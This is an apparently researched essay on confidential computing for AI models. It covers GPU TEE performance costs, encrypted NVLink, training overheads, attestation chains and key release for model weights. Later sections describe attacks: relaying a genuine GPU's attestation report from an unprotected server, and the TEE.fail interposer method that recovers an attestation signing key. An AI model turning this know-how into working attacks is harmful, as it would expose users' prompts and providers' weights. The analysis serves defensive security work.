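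In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA claims "up to" 98% of normal performance. The test used patched software and a model too large for one GPU, so the results also include the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Of the 14 combinations of prompt length and load that NVIDIA lists, only two lost 2% or less, and the average loss was 3.9%. A figure of 96% would describe the results better, though that is still a small loss for a protected service. The published table omits the time to the first token, which NVIDIA says it measured.

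That omission matters a little, because confidential mode often delays the first token more than the rest. For the small model on the H100, Zhu and colleagues found a 19% delay, but this lengthened the wait only from 24 to 29 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in a chat. Schambach and colleagues found a 38% delay for very short prompts but only 11% for prompts of 1,024 tokens, again because longer prompts give the GPU more to compute.

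### Loading models and moving conversations

Large transfers have no computation to hide behind. The 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model, for example, fit on one B200 but must first cross the link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured 51.6 gigabytes a second from the CPU to an unprotected GPU. With protection on, it reports about 10 gigabytes a second in one test and 3.5 in another. Dividing the size of the model by each rate gives the loading time:

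| Link | Measured rate | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 seconds |
| Protected, faster test | 10 GB/s | 14 seconds |
| Protected, slower test | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds |

The CPU is the bottleneck. In NVIDIA's current software, one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and a core of the type in this server can encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes a second. Adding threads doesn't help; with 16, the transfer rate from the CPU to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes a second.

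For a service that loads one model and runs it for weeks, an extra 11 or 37 seconds is irrelevant. The disk may be just as slow, since a solid-state drive that reads seven gigabytes a second needs 20 seconds to read a 140-gigabyte model. The delay matters more to a provider that swaps many rarely used models in and out of a few GPUs. If it loads a new model of that size from the host's memory every ten minutes, loading takes 0.5% of the GPU's time without protection, and 2.3% or 6.7% with it.

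KV caches cause a similar problem on a shorter timescale. They normally stay in the GPU's memory, but a busy service may move an idle conversation's cache to the host's larger memory and bring it back when the user replies. Llama 3.1 70B stores about 330 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so the cache for a conversation of 32,768 tokens takes 10.7 gigabytes. Bringing that cache back takes 0.2 seconds over the unprotected link, and 1.1 or 3.1 seconds at the two protected rates. The user has to wait for this transfer before the model can start to answer.

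A provider can avoid some of these transfers by keeping more conversations on the GPU, which then serves fewer users, or by recomputing a cache from the text. Software such as PipeLLM, a 2025 system that Gu and colleagues cite, can also try to encrypt data before the GPU requests it. TDISP and IDE would help more, because dedicated hardware would handle the encryption that now occupies one CPU core, and the GPU could fetch a stored conversation directly from the virtual machine's private memory.

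## Protecting a model spread over many accelerators

At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte. Holding it takes at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, not counting KV caches. Yet NVIDIA's confidential mode at first allowed only one GPU in each confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 still listed that limit for Blackwell, though as a temporary one. GPUs in separate virtual machines couldn't exchange data directly, so all data passing between the parts of a split model would have had to go through the CPUs.

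### How a model is split

Engineers can split a model in several ways, which differ in how much data the chips exchange. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism cuts every layer into slices, one per chip. Each chip then has only a partial result, so the chips must add their results in an operation called an all-reduce before they can continue.

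Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. The experts are spread across chips, and each token is sent to the chips that hold the experts it uses. With data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different data. The copies hardly communicate during inference, but during training they must combine their gradients at every step.

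Tensor parallelism usually produces the most traffic. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with two all-reduces each, and its intermediate result for one token is 8,192 numbers of two bytes. Processing a prompt of 8,192 tokens therefore takes 160 all-reduces of 134 megabytes each, about 21 gigabytes in total. Generating each token of the answer takes another 160, of only 16 kilobytes each. Encryption slows the large exchanges if it reduces the link's bandwidth, and the small ones if it adds a delay to each message.

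Traffic between accelerators is as sensitive as the data in GPU memory. It includes intermediate results that depend on the prompt, and some training methods also send the weights from chip to chip.

### Eight GPUs in one virtual machine

On Hopper, the copy engines would have to encrypt anything sent over NVLink. NVIDIA says that routing data through them adds delay and constrains how data can move, so it created a separate mode, Protected PCIe, which "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data". This mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. The link to the CPU stays encrypted, but data on NVLink is unencrypted.

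This is a reasonable defence against the operator's software, because no other customer uses the switches and NVIDIA extended attestation to check their configuration as well as the GPUs'.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, concedes that someone with physical access could still read the traffic, but gives some reasons why this would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably scarcer than PCIe analysers. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the equipment, which might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice errors or a slowdown. The reply calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

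These obstacles would probably deter a dishonest seller of cheap inference, but a state could build its own analyser. Detection by the customer is an especially weak obstacle, since a remote user can't easily tell a tapped link from an ordinary fault. NVLink is also easier to reach than the HBM, because its wires leave the sealed package and cross the circuit board. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on buses such as PCIe as a goal of confidential computing, but Hopper's multi-GPU mode doesn't extend that protection to NVLink.

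Blackwell's NVLink hardware has encryption circuits that run at or near full speed, according to the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The feature arrived later than NVIDIA's guide suggested. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the encrypted eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but that month's release notes allowed only one GPU. A customer on the forum gave eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine and found NVLink missing, but later confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver.

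| System | GPUs per protected unit | Total GPU memory | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, confidential mode | 1 | 80 GB | Not used |
| H100, Protected PCIe | 8 | 640 GB | Readable |
| B200, first release | 1 | 183 GB | Not used |
| B200, driver 590 | Up to 8 | 1,464 GB | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20,736 GB | Encrypted |

A model with a trillion one-byte weights doesn't fit in the H100 mode, but it fits on eight B200s, leaving about 460 gigabytes for KV caches and other data.

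### What encrypted NVLink costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measures the encrypted mode in detail. Confidential.ai used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s, and ran each test with protection on and off. It restarted the server between runs because leftover programs could distort the results. One early run showed a 16% performance loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%.

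The company first tested the links between four B200s. Encryption slowed large transfers by 11 to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. The paper gives a loss of 10% for exchanges that involve all the GPUs, but its figures show the speed of an all-reduce falling by 16%, from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Submitting work from the CPU also took longer in an eight-GPU virtual machine than in one with a single GPU.

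The main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, of which each token uses 6 billion. With 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time, eight GPUs using tensor parallelism lost 2.8% of their throughput in one set of repeated runs and 3.6% in another. Four GPUs lost 1.5% and produced 94% as many tokens as eight. But the test stored each weight in four bits, so the model took about 115 gigabytes and could have fit on one B200. The results may therefore not carry over fully to models that need eight GPUs.

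Confidential.ai then varied the settings. It also tested Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights at eight bits each and does need several GPUs.

| Model and set-up | Setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 8 GPUs, tensor parallel | 1 or 8 requests at a time | None measurable |
| | 16 requests | 3.4% |
| | 64 or 128 requests | 5.4% |
| | 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| | 512-token answers | 10.1% |
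| | 32,768-token prompts, 2,048-token answers | None measurable |
| MiniMax, 4 GPUs, partly tensor parallel | 4,000-token prompts, 256-token answers | 9.0% |
| | 32,000-token prompts, 256-token answers | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 8 GPUs, no tensor parallelism | 4,000-token prompts, 256-token answers | 11.1% |
| | 32,000-token prompts, 256-token answers | 1.9% |

Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little. Two tests of MiniMax with identical settings gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%.

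Confidential.ai attributes most of the loss to the large all-reduces done while the model processes the prompt. A longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens, which fits the results for different answer lengths. But if that is the cause, longer prompts should increase the loss. On eight GPUs with 1,024-token answers, the loss instead fell from 5.2% for 1,024-token prompts to 3.9% for 4,096-token ones. NVIDIA's test of Qwen3.5 on B300s shows a similar pattern, with an average loss of 4.9% for 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% for 8,192-token ones.

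The paper also recommends avoiding tensor parallelism for long prompts, based on the last two set-ups in the table. These differ in model, number of GPUs and precision as well as in how the model is split, though the paper says only the split differs. The advice is plausible because tensor parallelism sends more data, but the comparison doesn't show how much that matters.

Other tests showed larger losses. Yin and Wang (2026), of the inference provider Phala, measured a 13 to 27% drop in throughput on two Blackwell platforms, which they attributed mainly to the link to the CPU. Tinfoil (2026), which sells private inference, found that the increase in delay between tokens ranged from about 1%, with software adapted to confidential mode, to over 100%, with few simultaneous requests. An operator can therefore keep the loss to a few percent on eight GPUs, but only by tuning the software.

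### Protecting a whole rack

NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell NVL72 connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and it is unclear how much of it a customer can protect. *Secure AI*, a marketing document from the server maker Supermicro, says the version with Blackwell Ultra GPUs supports confidential virtual machines and keeps data encrypted on NVLink. But NVIDIA's description of protection across several Blackwell GPUs mentions only servers with up to eight. Nertney and Mandakolathur also list a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV as a requirement, and NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPU has neither. The rack probably can't protect all 72 GPUs as one unit.

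Its successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, is the first rack-scale platform to offer NVIDIA's confidential computing across the entire system, according to StorageReview. The protected domain includes the NVLink connections between GPUs and the separate links between GPUs and CPUs. In principle, one rack could hold a model with several trillion weights and still have plenty of memory for conversations. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" at this scale, but its published benchmark used B300s, and no measurements from a protected Rubin rack seem to have been published.

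*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) proposes HETEE, an older design to protect a rack of ordinary accelerators. HETEE puts the accelerators in a tamper-resistant box with a security controller, a small computer that runs its own operating system. PCIe switches connect each accelerator to either the ordinary host or the controller.

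When a customer needs protection, the controller takes over an accelerator and resets it to erase its memory. The customer's code and data arrive encrypted, and the controller decrypts them and runs the job. It then wipes the accelerator and can return it to the host. The host never controls an accelerator that holds a customer's secrets, so the accelerator doesn't need a TEE of its own.

The prototype used a reprogrammable chip as the controller and unmodified NVIDIA GPUs. On average, it lost 12.34% of its throughput for inference and 9.87% for training. *Confidential Computing for Cloud Security* (Agarwal and Cherukuri, 2025) reports that in a later rack-scale version, inference took 14.24% longer and training throughput fell by 0.60%.

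HETEE would be attractive for large models because the box could also protect unencrypted links between accelerators. But the researchers built only part of the design, and they assumed the box was tamper-resistant. *T-Edge* (2024) describes the chassis as having mechanisms to detect and respond to intrusion. An attacker who defeated them would find the data unencrypted. The controller also relies on each accelerator's firmware to erase everything when the accelerator resets. Several boxes working on one model would still need encrypted links between them.

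### Traffic between racks

Rubin racks communicate with one another over InfiniBand or Ethernet, using NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network cards and BlueField-4 processors. NVIDIA describes its confidential computing as extending across the rack. BlueField-4 also includes ASTRA, which StorageReview describes as a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. ASTRA could help keep customers apart, but it is presumably controlled by the operator, whom a TEE is supposed to exclude.

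On Hopper and Blackwell, confidential mode makes traffic between servers much slower. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode. Data must instead pass through bounce buffers into the virtual machine, which must encrypt it again before sending it over an untrusted network. The receiving server does the same in reverse. The encrypted link to the CPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, while the 400-gigabit network cards common in such servers can carry 50 gigabytes a second.

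This also affects serving, because some large services read prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, and have to move each conversation's KV cache between the two. Confidential.ai expects this transfer to be harder in confidential mode but did not measure it. TDISP would allow direct transfers again if the GPU and the network card both supported it.

Storage is easier to protect because a disk doesn't compute on the data, so software inside the TEE can encrypt files before they leave it.

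### Training

A provider can serve a frontier model from many separate racks, each with its own copy. But training one takes thousands of chips that must all exchange updates at every step, so a delay on one link can hold up the other chips.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a common arrangement in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model. Each GPU calculates gradients, which show how to adjust the weights to fit its share of the data. The GPUs then add up their gradients with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU passes a piece of its gradients to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. With *n* GPUs, adding up all the pieces takes *n* − 1 rounds and distributing the totals takes another *n* − 1.

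In every round, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. One training step with *k* all-reduces therefore requires this many cryptographic operations on each GPU:

operations = 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, needed 142 all-reduces per step, so each of four GPUs performed 1,704 operations. Each step took 41.6 times as long as without protection on four GPUs, and 81.8 times as long on eight. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown on four GPUs to about threefold.

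These figures may explain why NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper, but they overstate the overhead on newer chips. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs, which ran on the GPU's general-purpose cores. They checked these programs against only one H100 in confidential mode. Their GPT-2 tests also gave each GPU one example at a time, which left little computation to hide the encryption delay. A method that divides the weights among the GPUs had a much smaller overhead of 21% on two GPUs.

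Blackwell's hardware encryption does far better. Confidential.ai trained two of its own models on eight B200s and measured the time per step:

| Model | Unprotected | Protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, mostly 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43 billion weights, mixture-of-experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The company puts the training overhead at 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit result. It says 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But the 8-bit step was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, which doesn't fit that explanation and suggests that the set-up needed more tuning. Tinfoil reports a larger effect on training throughput, 18 to 32%, also on Blackwell.

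No published measurement seems to come close to the scale of a frontier training run. The earlier *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* reports an overhead of 3%, but for a small image classifier and a dataset of 60,000 images. Confidential.ai tested much larger models, though only on one server. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, about two thousand times as many GPUs as that server had.

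Results from one server can't be scaled up to many because they don't include the slow path between servers. If ten servers like Confidential.ai's shared one 16-bit training step, the computation would take about 1.4 seconds. Each server would hold a copy of the model divided among its eight GPUs, and each GPU would send and receive about 18 gigabytes of gradients. That would take 0.4 seconds at the network card's full speed but at least 1.8 seconds through the encrypted link to the CPU, which is longer than the computation. Adding servers would make the imbalance worse, since the computation per server would shrink while the gradients stayed the same size. Engineers could hide some of the delay by starting the exchange early, or reduce it by compressing the gradients, but an efficient large run would probably need direct encrypted transfers between servers.

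Hardware failures are also routine at this scale. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, about one every three hours. In a protected run, each replacement GPU would have to pass attestation and establish new keys before it received any data. If the virtual machine had to restart, its GPUs would lose their keys and erase their memory. The run would then resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other training state.

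Encrypting the checkpoint is easy, but its key must survive the failure without becoming visible to the operator. The training program must also recognise the latest checkpoint. Otherwise the operator could supply an older one, which would decrypt correctly and undo days of work. Frequent repairs also give technicians a legitimate reason to open the servers during the run.

Confidential mode makes it harder to find out why a run has slowed down, because it disables detailed profiling of the GPU. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Hopper's eight-GPU mode also can't replace the keys for the CPU link while the virtual machine is running, so a long run can crash if a channel runs out of initialisation vectors. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the virtual machine and start it again.

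## Proving to a remote user what is running

Encrypted memory and links protect a user's data only if the right machine holds the keys. A remote user can't physically inspect the server, so the evidence has to come from the chips, as signed attestation reports. A single NVIDIA GPU can produce good evidence about itself, but it is harder to prove that a GPU, a CPU and several other chips all belong to one protected machine.

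### One GPU's report

NVIDIA burns a secret Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacturing. It also issues a certificate for the key, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key. It derives this key at start-up by combining a fused secret with measurements (hashes) of its firmware:

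attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so modified firmware can't sign reports with the approved firmware's key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

A program called a verifier checks the report. NVIDIA's verifier can run inside the confidential virtual machine that uses the GPU, and it works as follows:

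1. It picks a nonce, a random number that the GPU must include in its report, so that the host can't supply an old one.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces this root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
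3. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates.
4. It requests the report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means failure.

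If every check passes, the report is strong evidence that a genuine GPU started with NVIDIA-approved firmware and settings, and that it signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. This assumes nobody has extracted the GPU's keys.

The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the driver, although some of its measurements are labeled "driver". In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested an H100 on Google Cloud and found that the GPU signs hashes of the firmware that the driver loads, but not of the driver itself. A malicious driver could tamper with the key exchange that protects the link to the GPU, so the user also needs the CPU's report, which covers the software in the virtual machine.

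The GPU's report does not identify the AI model. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, an inference service's documentation, lists checking the GPU and checking that the correct model is loaded as separate steps. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest properties of large generative models using an Intel CPU with TDX and an H100, but it relies on the CPU's report to vouch for the software that performs this attestation.

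| What the user wants to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Is the GPU genuine? | Certificate chain |
| Is its firmware approved? | GPU measurements and reference values |
| Which driver and serving software are running? | CPU report |
| Is the GPU attached to that CPU? | Neither report on its own |
| Are the right weights loaded? | A check by the attested software |
| Where is the machine? | Neither report |

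### Borrowed reports

A server with eight H100s and four NVLink switches has one CPU report, eight GPU reports and four switch reports. Network cards may add more. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a document from the internet standards body IETF, shows that NVIDIA also publishes reference values for their firmware. Thirteen valid reports prove that each of the thirteen components is genuine, but not that they are all in the same server.

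Suppose a dishonest seller of private inference has a protected server that nobody uses and an unprotected server that handles all the prompts. A customer connects to the unprotected server and sends a nonce. That server forwards the nonce to the protected one, whose GPU signs a valid report, and passes the report back to the customer. The signature, certificates, measurements and nonce are all correct, so the customer sends a prompt, and the seller reads it. The nonce prevents the seller from reusing an old report, but it doesn't prove that the report came from the server the customer is connected to.

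The usual defence relies on the CPU's report, which identifies the software in the virtual machine. The customer accepts only software that checks the attached GPU before using it. To get around this, the seller would have to run different software, which would change the CPU's measurements, or forge the CPU's report. The TEE.Fail researchers forged the report, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that their attack also defeats NVIDIA's protections, so a GPU's attestation is only as reliable as the CPU's.

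CENSUS had to link the CPU and GPU reports itself because Intel's combined service didn't yet work on Google Cloud. Its server created a new certificate and put the certificate's hash and the client's nonce into the CPU report. The client checked this report, then opened an encrypted connection to the server and confirmed that the server's certificate matched the hash. Over that connection, the server attested its GPU and returned the result. But the server chose the nonce for the GPU report, and the client had to trust the server's software to request that report from the right GPU. The CPU's measurements therefore had to cover that software.

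A related approach puts a hash of the GPU's report inside the CPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that uses this method on computers rented from strangers. The hash goes in a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with data it chooses, which is far too small for a whole GPU report. The CPU's signature then covers both reports, so nobody can replace the GPU report later. Dishonest software could still insert a borrowed GPU report at the start, so the client must check the software's measurements here too.

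### Combined attestation services

Intel offers composite attestation, which checks the CPU and GPUs in one request. Intel's client collects separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver (Intel, 2026). Intel's service verifies the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and returns both results in one signed token. The shared token doesn't prove that the chips share a server. The user still has to rely on the software that collected the evidence for that.

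One request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for a typical server. A Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs would need nine requests, and the customer would have to confirm that all nine tokens described the same rack. Intel's list of validated chips, last updated in June 2026, includes the H100 and B200 but not Rubin.

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are also working on a common format for combined attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), defines an optional field that states whether all the components are provably bound to one another. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown". A customer should release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted. The draft does not specify how to bind the components.

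The draft's assumptions also fit poorly with large models. It assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, but GPUs do this when they run one model together. It also assumes that the hardware never changes after the machine is set up. If an operator replaces a broken GPU, the whole machine must be attested again. That is reasonable for a single server but awkward for a training run with frequent repairs.

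TDISP would bind the GPU to the CPU more directly, because the CPU side authenticates the GPU before the two chips set up their encrypted link. A dishonest operator could relay the authentication to a genuine GPU elsewhere, but that GPU would then hold the link's keys, so the substitute GPU in the server couldn't read the traffic. TDISP doesn't cover the NVLink connections between GPUs, which need separate checks. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's 590 driver still supported only bounce buffers, but the July 2026 version of the draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a label for GPU reports made in a TDISP mode.

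### Proving where the machine is

Even perfectly bound reports could come from a server in the attacker's physical possession. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes adding evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a computer loads as it starts. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The TPM and the CPU's TEE both measure parts of the same start-up process, so a verifier can compare their measurements and reject reports from different machines.

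This design has been implemented for Intel TDX on Google Cloud, and a proof in a formal model shows that it prevents relay attacks. AMD's SEV-SNP can't support it yet because it measures a virtual machine only at launch. The design assumes that the cloud company won't attack its own hardware, since a scandal would hurt its business more than the theft would help. That assumption is plausible when only one customer's prompts are at stake, but less so if a government orders the company to cooperate.

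A simpler method may suit a company that owns its servers. Intel's sample tokens contain a separate identifier for each GPU, and the format by Kostal and colleagues includes one for the CPU platform. The company could list these identifiers when it installs the machines and refuse to send weights to any other machines. A chat user has no such list unless the provider publishes one.

### Releasing the key to the weights

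Attestation is most useful when a computer enforces the result. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the company Confidential AI, uses the example of a developer that licenses a model to a customer but doesn't want the customer to copy it. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the customer the encrypted file, and gives the key to a key broker, a server that releases the key only to approved software in a TEE.

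When the customer starts the model server, the virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its CPU report. The broker checks the CPU and GPU evidence, encrypts the key for the model weights with the temporary public key, and sends back the result. Only that virtual machine can decrypt the reply. It then uses the key to decrypt the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

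The weights are therefore briefly readable inside the CPU's TEE. NVIDIA's current design needs TEEs in both the CPU and the accelerator, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement that needs one only in the accelerator. The accelerator would obtain the key itself, and the CPU would pass along data that it couldn't read. The CPU and its operating system could then no longer leak the weights.

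A CPU report normally covers what the virtual machine contained at launch, but Kubernetes starts applications later, in packages called containers. Two containers on one machine therefore have identical reports, so a customer's own program could request the key intended for the model server. The company Confidential AI solves this by adding the application's identity to the report. A container with different code or start-up settings can then fetch the encrypted weights but not the key. The company's system, described in *C8s (2026)*, also includes GPU evidence in the same report.

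The broker also needs protection, because whoever controls it can take every key. Confidential AI runs its broker in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA tells customers to install Trustee, a broker that works with NVIDIA GPUs, in a trusted environment.

CENSUS compares using a broker with sealing a key to the virtual machine, so that only the same machine in the same state can recover it. Sealing works without a network connection, but the owner can't withdraw the key later. A broker can refuse the next request, though it can't recall weights that a running machine has already decrypted.

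### Encrypting a prompt to the right machine

In a private chat service, the user's software can verify the server before it sends a prompt. The software sends a nonce and receives an attestation report that contains a hash of the server's public key. If the report is valid, the software encrypts the prompt with that key. The front end, the reseller and the operator can forward the prompt, but only the attested virtual machine can read it.

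The attestation report must be securely tied to the user's connection, and researchers have found weaknesses in that link. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard protocol for encrypted connections. The evidence identifies the server's software but not the server itself, so an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks. Affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, and Contrast, from Edgeless Systems.

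This is a serious flaw for a service with many identical servers, because one compromised machine could endanger users of the others. But the attacker also needs a way to redirect traffic. Checking the server's identity or location as well as its software should make the attack harder.

### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA runs the three services that GPU attestation depends on. One verifies reports, another distributes reference values, and the third answers revocation queries. Customers can send evidence to NVIDIA's verification service or run a verifier themselves. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's cloud service.

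CENSUS warns that a client who accepts an attestation service's verdict without comparing it with the original report trusts the service instead of the hardware. During its tests, the company found a bug in Intel's service. It didn't consider the bug malicious but cited it as evidence that the risk is real. A customer who uses an NVIDIA GPU already has to trust NVIDIA's keys and firmware, so using NVIDIA's verifier mainly adds the risk of a bug or break-in at the service.

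The same dependence exists on the CPU side. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so Intel could sign a false report that passes every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely.

A local verifier gives the customer more control, but the customer still depends on NVIDIA. Intel says its local option still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation status. With the standard option, Intel issues no token if NVIDIA's verification service is down, and a model server that restarts during the outage might be unable to get its decryption key. A company might want to keep its most valuable weights in a data centre with no internet connection. The operator would then need to import copies of NVIDIA's data and decide how old a revocation record could be before it was no longer trusted.

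The services also give NVIDIA some information about its customers. NVIDIA's terms for the research version state that it collects the customer's IP address and GPU details, including the GPU's identity. They also prohibit production use.

### Replacing flawed firmware

When NVIDIA fixes a flaw in a GPU's firmware, it has to publish new reference values, and the operator has to install the new version and reset the GPU. Some of the firmware comes with the driver, which is part of the virtual machine's image, so the CPU's measurements change too. Key brokers and users' software then need the new values before they accept the updated machine. Operators may also hesitate to update quickly. When CENSUS installed driver version 565 instead of the recommended 550, the virtual machine crashed.

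A match with published reference values doesn't mean the firmware is current, so users also need to reject old versions. For example, the IETF page shows that NVIDIA's service offered values for driver 535.104.05, while the GPUs in Intel's 2026 example used the later version 590.48.01. NVIDIA can block an old version by revoking the certificate for that version's reference values, or the verifier can set a minimum version.

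Intel's experience suggests that vendors can take a long time to revoke trust in vulnerable machines. After researchers disclosed the ÆPIC Leak and another SGX problem in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Vendors have a reason to wait, since revoking trust immediately could shut down customers who haven't had time to update.

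Extracted keys are a harder problem than flawed firmware. In Intel's sample token, the certificate for the GPU's report doesn't expire until the end of the year 9999, so a stolen key would remain usable until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the certificate. A flaw in the GPU's permanent boot code would be worse still. A firmware update couldn't replace that code, so NVIDIA might have to revoke every affected chip.

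### Could an ordinary user check this?

An ordinary user can't realistically check certificates and hashes by hand, so an app has to verify the CPU and GPU reports, reject outdated firmware, compare the software's hash with an approved value, and encrypt the prompt to the attested key. If the provider wrote the app, the user still has to trust the provider not to weaken these checks. Chat websites are particularly difficult because the provider sends the checking code again at each visit and could change it for one person.

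An independent app would help, but its developer would still have to find out what the approved hashes represent. Even specialists can do this only in part. CENSUS reproduced one of the CPU report's main measurements from a public Ubuntu image. It reproduced the measurement of Google's start-up firmware with a Google tool, although some of the source code was unavailable. It could not reproduce the measurement of Intel's TDX module and had to accept the vendor's value.

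## Attackers with physical access

Attestation depends on signing keys stored in machines that the operator controls. A TEE is meant to exclude the operator, but the operator can take a server apart at any time. In autumn 2025, academics published three attacks that let someone with this access defeat server TEEs using cheap equipment. The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, acknowledges that the attacks need physical access but objects, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

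Physical attacks vary widely in difficulty. A server's ordinary memory comes in modules that plug into sockets, so an attacker can place an interposer between a module and its socket to observe or alter the signals. Attacking a sealed chip takes a laboratory. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists ion beams that cut into a chip, optical probes that read its logic and memory, and laser pulses that disturb chosen signals.

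Laboratory attacks often destroy the chip, which helps protect the data inside a running GPU but protects keys less well. An attacker can buy a GPU, destroy it to extract its signing key, and use the key afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such an extraction from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and it was unnecessary in 2025 because the CPU's memory modules were easier to attack.

### Why the encryption leaks

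Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt each 16-byte block of memory using a secret key *K* and the block's address:

ciphertext = E_K(address, data)

Because the formula contains no version number, an attacker recording the connection can see when a value recurs at an address, but not what the value is. If a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there, and an attacker who learns which answer one of them represents can read every later answer. A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes this as building a dictionary for each block.

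The method reveals little about data that rarely repeats. A 16-byte block holds eight model weights at two bytes each, and the host normally writes them to memory only once. This kind of interposer therefore wouldn't let an attacker simply copy a model as it passed through the CPU's memory. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because programs process them in small pieces.

Intel's attestation uses a signature method with a private key *d* and a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. If *h* is the hash of the signed message, and *r* and *s* make up the signature, then, in arithmetic modulo a fixed prime:

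s = (h + r·d) / k, and therefore d = (s·k − h) / r

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can compute the private key. The signing program cuts *k* into short pieces and uses each piece to select an entry from a small table. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matched it against the entries the program selected. They recovered *k* piece by piece and needed only one signing operation to obtain the key.

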